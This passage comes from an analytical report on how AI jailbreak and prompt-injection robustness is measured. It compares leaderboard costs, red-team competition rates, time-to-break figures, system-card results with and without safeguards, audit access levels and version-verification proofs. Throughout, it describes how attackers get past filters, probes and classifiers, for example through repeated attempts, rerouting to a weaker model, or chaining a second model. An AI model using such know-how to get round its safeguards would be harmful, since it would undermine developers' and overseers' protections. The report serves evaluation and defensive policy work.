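Without the cheap screen, the attacker would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much in the domains that broke.

Both ways of calculating the cost put the systems in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. But for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, which lower the average cost without making the first one easier to find.

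The announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain is also overstated. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and the technical report lists none for biology on Grok 4.5.

When no attack succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to 3, the largest expected number of successes compatible with seeing none at 95% confidence. This is the 3/n rule again, and it gives a lower limit of about $14,200. The limit is the same for all five domains on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it cannot show which of these combinations of model and domain is hardest to break. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The limit applies only to someone who draws attacks at random from the same pool, and an attacker with a better method might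 pay far less.

None of the figures include the work of building the toolkit. An attacker would also pay more than the estimate if the company kept closing their accounts. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating what an attack would really cost.

### A gain in biology and nowhere else

Grok 4.5 was more robust than Grok 4.3 in biology only. The expert's 500 attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more of them overall on Grok 4.5. Testing only biology would have shown a clear improvement, which adding up all five domains would have hidden.

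The pattern suggests that the company added a safeguard specifically for biology, perhaps a filter or extra training. Timm and colleagues provide one clue by reporting how often each API blocked a plain harmful request before the model produced any text. The table averages these rates across their two sets of requests.

| Plain requests blocked | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
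|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, biology was the only domain in which the API blocked most plain requests and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak. An effective input filter for biology would explain both results. But the block rates cover plain requests rather than attacks, and there are no matching figures for Grok 4.3, so nobody outside the company can say whether a new filter produced Grok 4.5's gain over Grok 4.3. The chemistry results are another reason for caution in interpreting the blocks, since Grok 4.5's API blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the easiest domain for an attacker who needed only one jailbreak.

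GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the chemical attacks even though its API blocked only about 1% of the plain chemical requests. Most of that resistance must come from another safeguard, such as the model's training, a monitor or an output filter. Fable 5's API, by contrast, blocked every plain request in every domain, which masked how the model itself would have answered them.

FAR.AI tested each system as a whole and could not switch off individual components, so the leaderboard cannot show that the safeguards FAR.AI recommends caused the good results. FAR.AI recommends filtering requests and replies, monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's. It bases this advice on published research, including Anthropic's work on probes, and on its own experience of attacking AI systems. The results fit the advice, because the systems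 that withstood the attacks came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have been improving layered safeguards since the middle of 2025. But two companies are too few to separate the effect of the layers from everything else those companies do differently.

The test also left out adaptive attacks, because searching for one against each live system would have cost too much at this scale. Timm and colleagues accept that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore favours Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had already announced an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

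The leaderboard also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a system that refused to discuss chemistry at all would do well on it. A newer index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques.

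The leaderboard's results come from two particular weeks. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6, so the July biology result applies to an older version of the system.

### One attempt or thousands

Outside results for newer models come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public competitions to attack them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. These are the results for three models that it added in November 2026:

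| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are for a single attempt, but an attacker may make many. If every attempt to get chemical help from GPT-6.2 Astra had the same independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The published rate does not show whether the risk is spread evenly like this or comes from a few attacks that always work.

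The tracker's percentages also cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts. If a system gave harmful answers to 3% of attempts but no single attack worked on three quarters of the goals in a domain, FAR.AI would record a zero.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and it takes the attacks for its tests from its competitions. The tracker therefore tests a new model mostly with attacks that people developed against other models. In the competitions, people can adapt to the model they are attacking, although Gray Swan does not tell them which model it is. The latest competition ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Of the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the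 easiest, at 11.4%.

The success rate is low, even among people who can adapt and hope to win prizes, because every failed message counts as an attempt. Someone who sends 300 failed messages while developing an attack, and then succeeds with the next one, has a success rate of about 0.3%, even if the finished attack would work every time from then on. The average also mixes people of very different skill, since only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke any model.

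For worst-case robustness, it matters more that attacks sometimes succeeded against even the hardest of the ranked models. If participants had spread their messages evenly over the 26 models in the competition, GPT-6.1 Terra would have failed about 650 times. The number of messages or hours the best participants needed to first break each model would better show how well it resists a determined attacker.

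### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long it takes to get past a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, stated that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but that the effort varied greatly. For one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers to biological misuse requests. For another, released six months later, the same task required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

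The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the institute itself does not name the two systems or state that they came from the same company, so the second may not be a successor to the first. The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the domains that companies defend most heavily.

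Other measurements show that the gains were uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it surely depends on who is attacking and what they already know. FAR.AI's results from the following summer show a similar pattern. Biology was the best-defended domain on the weaker systems, and there were large gaps between companies.

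The UK AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much effort and money a company puts into its safeguards, rather than on how capable its model is. Its evidence includes a comparison of models' scores on a difficult science test with how often a set of attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (an R² of 0.097). But this comparison measures average robustness over a set of attacks, and capability could still be more strongly linked to the time an expert needs to break a system's safeguards.

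The model that took five hours to break in one domain and ten minutes in others is better evidence, because a single model's general capability can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference. Investment in biological safeguards is a natural explanation, though the institute also points out that domains with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. "Investment" covers extra filters, training, monitoring and the quick repair of known weaknesses, so a developer cannot tell from this finding which of these to invest in.

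### Whether a costlier attack counts as progress

Developers and the institute treat the rising effort needed for attacks as progress. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved because most models still produce harmful replies under attack. They add that rare successes matter more as models become more capable. The two sides largely agree on the facts, since the institute also reports breaking everything it tested, but they disagree about how large a budget to give the attacker.

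Rando and colleagues ask, in effect, whether a successful attack exists. They argue from other people's studies and do not measure worst-case robustness over time. A test of whether any attack exists could not show gradual progress anyway, because a system that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes a year would both fail.

If worst-case robustness means resistance to the best attack within a stated budget, then making a system take longer to break can be real progress. An attacker with one hour of expert time can break the system that took the institute ten minutes, but may not break the one that took seven hours. An attacker with ten hours can break both. The improvement applies only to budgets between ten minutes and seven hours, so a claim of progress should state the budget.

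A successful search that took seven hours shows that seven hours can be enough, but someone else might succeed in one. Such a result sets an upper limit on the least effort an attack requires, while a guarantee of security would need a lower limit. FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is a lower limit, but only for random draws from its own pool of fixed attacks. No outside test has produced a lower limit that covers every kind of attack.

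The comparison between the institute's two systems still favours the defenders. Davies reports that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improved. If better-equipped testers still needed 40 times as long, the safeguards had probably become much stronger. This is reasonable evidence of worst-case progress in protecting the best-defended systems against biological misuse by attackers who have hours to spend. There is much less evidence of such progress in other domains, and none against attackers who can spend months.

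Even a real increase in the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak may not protect a system for long. Once one attacker has found it, anyone who learns of it can reuse it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The speed of repair may therefore matter as much as the difficulty of discovery, and none of these tests measures it. Automation can also replace hours of expert work with computing time, which makes jailbreaks easier to find even if the system has not changed.

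Seven hours is less than a working day, and a criminal group or a government could easily afford $14,200. Obstacles of this size should stop many casual attackers, especially those without the expertise of the institute's testers, but they would not stop an organisation determined to get the answer.

An attacker can also choose which company's system to attack. If one system can be made to give the same help for about $100 and another for $14,000, strengthening the second does nothing to stop someone who is willing to use either. FAR.AI makes this argument for a minimum standard that all developers would have to meet. In response to a similar worry, the institute says that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still give society time to prepare, because dangerous abilities tend to appear in those systems first and reach cheaper, less protected ones later. This depends on the most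 capable systems also being the best defended, and the institute found only a weak link between capability and the strength of safeguards.

Rando and colleagues accept that layers of filters and secrecy about their design protect users, but they also warn that these protections prevent outsiders from testing a system rigorously, especially a closed one. When FAR.AI finds nothing wrong with Fable 5, the system may be robust, or it may be vulnerable to an attack that only someone who knew the design would think to try. Most researchers who know the design work for the developer or under an agreement with it.

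## Developers' reports and evaluations with inside access

A developer can run the same attacks with a safeguard on and off, a comparison outsiders need but usually cannot make. Developers publish some of these results in system cards. Anthropic's 2026 cards include several such comparisons, mostly for prompt injection. OpenAI and Google have published figures that separate the components less clearly.

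### A gain that can be divided

Anthropic ran an unusually complete comparison for Claude for Chrome, which lets Claude operate a web browser. It attacked four models with a program that tries and combines many known prompt injection techniques. Each model was tested without the product's safeguards, with the old ones, and with improved ones, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts in each setup.

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
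|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones would lower the attack success rate (ASR) by 9.4 points, from 10.8% to 1.4%. If the model changes first, it accounts for 3.2 points of the drop and the safeguards for 6.2. If the safeguards change first, they account for 8.9 points and the model for 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley shares of 7.55 points for the safeguards and 1.85 for the model.

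The improved safeguards cut each model's success rate by 80% to 86%, so their effect seems to depend little on the model. Because the safeguards are a bundle, these figures cannot show which part helped. A fair comparison of the old and improved versions would also need to include how often each refuses benign requests.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reported prompt injection results by number of attempts. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

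### Fewer successes, nearly as many broken tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 simulated coding tasks, using earlier Claude models as targets, then gave it 200 attempts per task against newer models. It also trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results with and without Anthropic's prompt injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

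| System | First attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Tasks broken by stronger attacker, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 and 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 and 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 and 35 |

On Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on every task. On Fable 5.1, they cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but only two more tasks had no successful attack. The probes therefore help a lot against an attacker with one try but hardly at all against one with 200.

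Changing the attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 did better than either Fable model against the first attacker, but worse than both against the stronger attacker when the probes were off. A customer who had seen only the results against the first attacker would have had little reason to expect this.

Anthropic calls the threat model highly permissive, because the attacker practised on the test tasks and because repeated attempts raise a real attacker's risk of detection. Both points are fair, but Gray Swan ran its first attacker on the newer models without further training, so an attacker who could practise on those models might have done better.

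### A safeguard that brings in an older model

Much of Fable 5.1's score in this test reflects responses from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers when Fable 5.1's cyber classifier flags a request. Against the stronger attacker and without the probes, the classifier rerouted about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on one of these. Nearly nine in ten of the rerouted requests must have ended in a successful attack. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and no attack on those succeeded.

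Fable 5.1 may well be far more robust than Opus 4.8, and the classifier may well have made the system easier to hijack by sending some requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier is meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, and it could do this well while exposing innocent users to prompt injection through a weaker model. But because the classifier decided which requests each model received, it may instead have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the feeble ones. Running the same test with the classifier off would separate these explanations, but Anthropic published no such run.

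Anthropic's other tests give mixed evidence on whether attacks succeed more often when they are rerouted to an older model. In a browser test with 110 simulated situations and ten attempts at each, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards. About 16% of attempts were rerouted, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was about 12% for rerouted attempts and under 1% for the rest. On a Gray Swan benchmark built from 1,804 attacks, however, rerouting made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 rerouted runs and in four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

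Anthropic did directly compare the model with and without rerouting in its audit of the model's general behaviour. Fable 5.1 with its substitute models scored slightly worse on this measure than Mythos 5.1, the same model without substitutes, because the substitutes answered some requests that the newer model would have refused.

With "auto mode" on, none of the 1,100 browser attempts succeeded. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic reported results only for the combination, so they don't show how much each component contributed. The attacks were a fixed set taken from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7.

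### What the model does without help

Anthropic also reports how its models respond to harmful requests with and without the system prompt used on Claude.ai, its consumer website. The test covered 16 policy areas and seven languages and left out the filters and monitors that Anthropic adds in production.

| Model | Harmful requests mishandled, no system prompt | On Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | On Claude.ai |
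|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1 had the worst result of the four models without the prompt and practically tied for the best with it. Someone who tested only the website would have missed the decline in the model's own behaviour. Companies that build on the API without their own safety instructions would not benefit from the prompt. Anthropic's judge was deliberately strict, and many of the replies it marked down discouraged the harmful act while giving some practical detail.

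Unusually, this table reports both the reduction in harmful replies and the increase in refusals of harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the prompt reduced harmful replies by nearly five percentage points and increased unnecessary refusals by about a third of a point. But the requests were single messages, and most involved no attempt to get around the safeguards, so the result describes average behaviour, not performance against a determined attacker.

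Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports a similar decline. Without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's. A system's robustness can therefore stay the same, or even improve, while the model inside it refuses malicious requests less often.

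On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the improvement to new techniques for training the model itself, which followed earlier work on the surrounding classifiers.

The benefit to the whole product could be much smaller. If the classifiers already blocked most of the requests that Astra has learned to refuse, the training mainly adds a second layer against the same attacks. Checking this would require the success rates for both models with the classifiers on and off, the same four-cell table as in the example of two filters. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. That makes general overcaution a less likely explanation for the gain, although the claim covers a wider range of requests than the cyber test.

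How OpenAI chose the jailbreaks also matters. OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing, which shows that old weaknesses are still fixed. It has also run new automated attacks against Astra, and of the two tests, only this one can reveal new weaknesses.

Google's published evidence is harder to use because Kurakin and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind did not isolate the effect of the filters. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving the results. He also found several cases of this in Anthropic's much longer card.

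### Budgets, refusals and exact versions

Anthropic hired outside testers to try to jailbreak Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and published some of the time and queries they used. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions.

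Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that none was a working attack produced by Fable 5.1 alone. One involved help that Anthropic's policy allows, and six ended without a working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model.

Whether those four count depends on the threat model. A real attacker can also use a second model, so requiring Fable 5.1 to do everything alone favors the defender. Anthropic replies that weaker models would probably produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, the attacker gained nothing from Fable 5.1 and the safeguards worked. This is an expectation, which the testers could check by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same 74 hours.

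Anthropic's internal attacker has a stated limit of 400 calls to the model. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. Before comparing Fable 5.1 with older models, Anthropic replaced some of the tasks and updated the program that looks for cheating. It then reran the test on the older models, so the scores it compared came from the same test.

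The filters' effect on harmless requests is less clear than their strength. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are likely to be harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive security work than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

Even the version being tested can be uncertain. The Claude.ai figures for Fable 5.1 come from tests with a "near-final" system prompt, which may differ from the one customers received. Gray Swan also found that some results in earlier cards were mislabeled. The testers had meant to run the newest Claude models without extended reasoning, but a changed API default had switched it on. An independent researcher could easily make the same mistake, since even a specialist company working with the developer made it.

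### Which access answers which question

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that a system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from its replies alone, so testers have to guess which inputs matter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the tested replies without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access does not let an auditor study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

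White-box access permits stronger and more efficient attacks, so a system that survives them has passed a harder test. It also lets auditors retrain a model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its safety training hides. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use these to choose better tests and to trace a problem to a decision the developer made.

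Companies have disputed the need for inside access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the evidence on adaptive attacks supports them on worst-case performance.

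For attribution, however, the amount of access matters less than the kind. A tester who had the model's full weights but knew nothing about the filters could not explain why the finished product refused a request. A tester who saw only replies but could switch each filter off could fill in the whole table. Different questions therefore need different permissions:

| What the tester receives | What the tester can find out |
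|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary customer can break the whole system |
| Signals showing which component blocked a request | Where attacks stop, apart from what masking hides |
| Switches for individual components | How much each component contributes against a given set of attacks |
| A model without safety training or filters | How much harm a successful attack could enable |
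| Filter scores or the model's internal numbers | How the system holds up against a much better-informed attacker |
| Design documents and internal test results | Which weaknesses to look for, and which tests the developer never ran |

Developers have given government institutes several kinds of inside access. Anthropic has given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart prototype filters, the filters' scores during attacks, and versions of its systems with different levels of protection. OpenAI set up special test configurations for the UK institute and shared non-public tools and design details, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or better classifiers. OpenAI then used the universal jailbreaks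 the institute had found to measure improvements to its monitoring.

That last step tested only known jailbreaks. The institute's guidance on safeguards asks developers to state what a safeguard must achieve before they gather evidence about it, and to plan how they will reassess it after release. A developer who follows this advice cannot choose the standard after seeing the results.

Developers can also reduce the access they give. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on, because it wants tighter security as its models become more capable. Gray Swan could compare Fable 5.1 with and without the prompt injection probes, but it could not turn off the cyber classifier that sent many requests to Opus 4.8. The rule reasonably protects against theft or misuse of an unguarded model, but it prevented the one comparison that would have explained the most surprising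 result in the card.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Outside evaluators with privileged access still depend on the developer's terms. When METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated how far Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, it had API access for ten business days. The evaluation did not cover the model's safeguards. METR received no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR published these terms, so readers can take them into account.

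*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for such differences. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. At the fourth level, they could rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

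Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Readers can use the scale to judge how far to trust a finding, but they still need the details of the test. Even a highly trustworthy audit would not measure a product's individual components if it attacked only the complete product.

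Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An audit should list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and those conclusions should lapse automatically when a condition changes. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, for example, this rule would have meant withdrawing any earlier finding about biological jailbreaks until someone had repeated the test. They suggest combining occasional deep audits with automated monitoring, which could detect when an API starts to behave differently.

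Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Act does not specify which technical tests count as good evidence. A 2025 Code of Practice adds more detail. Companies that sign it commit to scientific rigour, including results that others could reproduce, and to giving independent evaluators adequate access, in some cases to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. They send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish shortened ones.

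A test on a changing product can meet the Code's standard of reproducibility only if the developer keeps the tested version, including its filters. To attribute robustness to the safeguards, an evaluator also needs to test both the protected version and a version with few safeguards in the same way.

### What an open pipeline can check from outside

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models without the developers' cooperation. They took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them into the Code's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anyone can inspect the pipeline's code, trace a score to the benchmarks behind it and run the tests again.

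The team suspected that some models had seen the public items in training, so it left the original wording out of the scores. It instead scored models on four rewritten versions of each item and a simulated work situation containing the same harmful request. Users can view the average over these conditions or a "worst case", which is the average of each item's lowest score. Models scored 14 to 37 points lower on the worst case than on the average.

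Some of that drop would occur even if the rewriting had no effect. Suppose a model passes each of five conditions 90% of the time, independently. Its average score is 90%, but it passes all five only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time, so its worst-case score is 31 points lower. A fair comparison would run the same wording five times and subtract the resulting drop.

Human reviewers also found that 17% of the sampled changes did not preserve the original harm, so some low scores may reflect a different request. Nobody searched for the wording most likely to defeat each model, so the lowest score from the five prepared versions is far from the worst case.

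The pipeline can check whether a published score follows from the recorded replies and whether a model's behaviour stays consistent when the wording changes. It cannot identify which component caused a refusal, confirm which version of the model replied, or establish that a company complies with the law. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge the last limitation, but only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard felt they understood what its scores did not represent.

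### Proving which version was tested

Technical proofs could help show whether the version of a system that was evaluated is the one customers are using. The developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the system without publishing the system itself. During the test, the evaluator would receive evidence that each reply came from a system with that fingerprint. A customer who later received evidence of the same fingerprint would know that the evaluation applies to the version now in use.

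*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes three main ways to produce such evidence. One is confidential computing, in which a processor measures the software and model it has loaded and signs a statement about them. Some current chips can do this, but the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer, and the chips offer limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically tamper with them. Present versions are also generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

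A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a particular computation produced a reply, without revealing the numbers used in the computation. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the reply. Researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for leading models now look plausible within some years.

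The third method is to recompute a sample of the replies. Suppose a developer secretly used a different model for 1% of replies. If a trusted party reran 300 randomly chosen requests and could always recognise a mismatch, it would catch at least one substitution about 95% of the time. This is difficult in practice because a system may not repeat its replies exactly even when the developer has made no substitutions. Researchers at the workshop presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

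It appears possible with current methods to prove which model version is running, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype with a signature that ties each reply to a specific set of weights. This would be useful, since it would have revealed that Opus 4.8 had answered in place of Fable 5.1. But a new filter or system prompt would not change the weights, so the signature would stay the same. For robustness, the signature would also have to cover the filters, the router, their settings and any special treatment of the account.

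Even a perfect proof would not make a weak test stronger, but similar techniques could allow better tests. An evaluator could attack a system without revealing the attacks to the developer or seeing the system's details.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

Developers have good reasons to hide parts of their defences. For example, Nasr and colleagues' attack on the MELON defence worked less often when the attackers didn't know its design. Block labels help attackers as well as testers, and a company that disclosed its thresholds and training data would save attackers much of the work of finding them.

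Secrecy hides weaknesses from people who would report them as well as from people who would exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so hidden designs have not stopped skilled testers. An honest researcher with little time and no special access may give up sooner than a criminal who expects to profit. Secrecy then improves the product's reputation more than its security if the public hears only that outside tests found nothing.

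Developers already reveal more than strict secrecy would allow. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the design of its cyber safeguard, which pairs a probe with a language model. It has also published a detailed list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and are not meant to block. The list lets an outsider distinguish a failure from permitted help, and it probably gives an attacker little that a few trial requests would not.

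Attack success rates for each combination of components reveal more than a general description of the safeguards but less than a blueprint. Attackers could use them to find the weakest layer. But Anthropic already publishes such rates for prompt injection, without the thresholds, the training data or the successful attacks. Similar figures for jailbreaks seem unlikely to be much more dangerous, at least if the company fixed the worst weaknesses before publishing.

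The usual compromise is to give auditors confidential access and publish a summary. Brundage and colleagues recommend a version in which auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else gets a redacted one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Financial auditors and companies that test consumer products work under comparable rules.

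How well this works depends on what the summary includes. "No universal jailbreak found" is of little use unless the summary also gives the hours spent, the access testers had and the threshold for success. A tester could publish all of these, along with the attack success rate and benign refusal rate for each combination of components, while keeping the attacks secret. The public could then calculate how much each component contributes without learning enough to repeat an attack.

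Readers would still have to trust the tester, who may hope for more work from the same developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that companies cannot choose a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit. Companies should be able to correct factual errors, but the tester should control the conclusions. This matters when the two disagree, as in the Trajectory Labs results, where the testers reported 11 possible breaks and the developer counted none. The transcripts would show which count is right, but the public can read only the developer's description of them.

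## Two disputed results from 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of one reported jailbreak. In August a security researcher hijacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, less than three weeks after Anthropic published a test in which all 720 attempts to hijack it failed. Anthropic argued that the first result was minor and that the second did not reveal a flaw.

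### The restriction of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5. Both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality and announced that it would disable both models for every customer (*Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

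According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government's letter did not explain the security concern. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a possible, narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

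Anthropic replied that narrow jailbreaks can beat every safeguard in the industry. If so, the Amazon report could not show that Fable 5 was less robust than its competitors, because they would fail the same test. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

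### Whether outsiders could check the repair

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

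It is easier than usual to tell which component helped here, because Anthropic named the one it changed. But it did not publish the number of attempts behind the 99% or how much more often the system refused benign requests. The classifier may have reached 99% by learning to recognise the technique, or simply by becoming stricter about all security questions. The figure also covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence about new ones.

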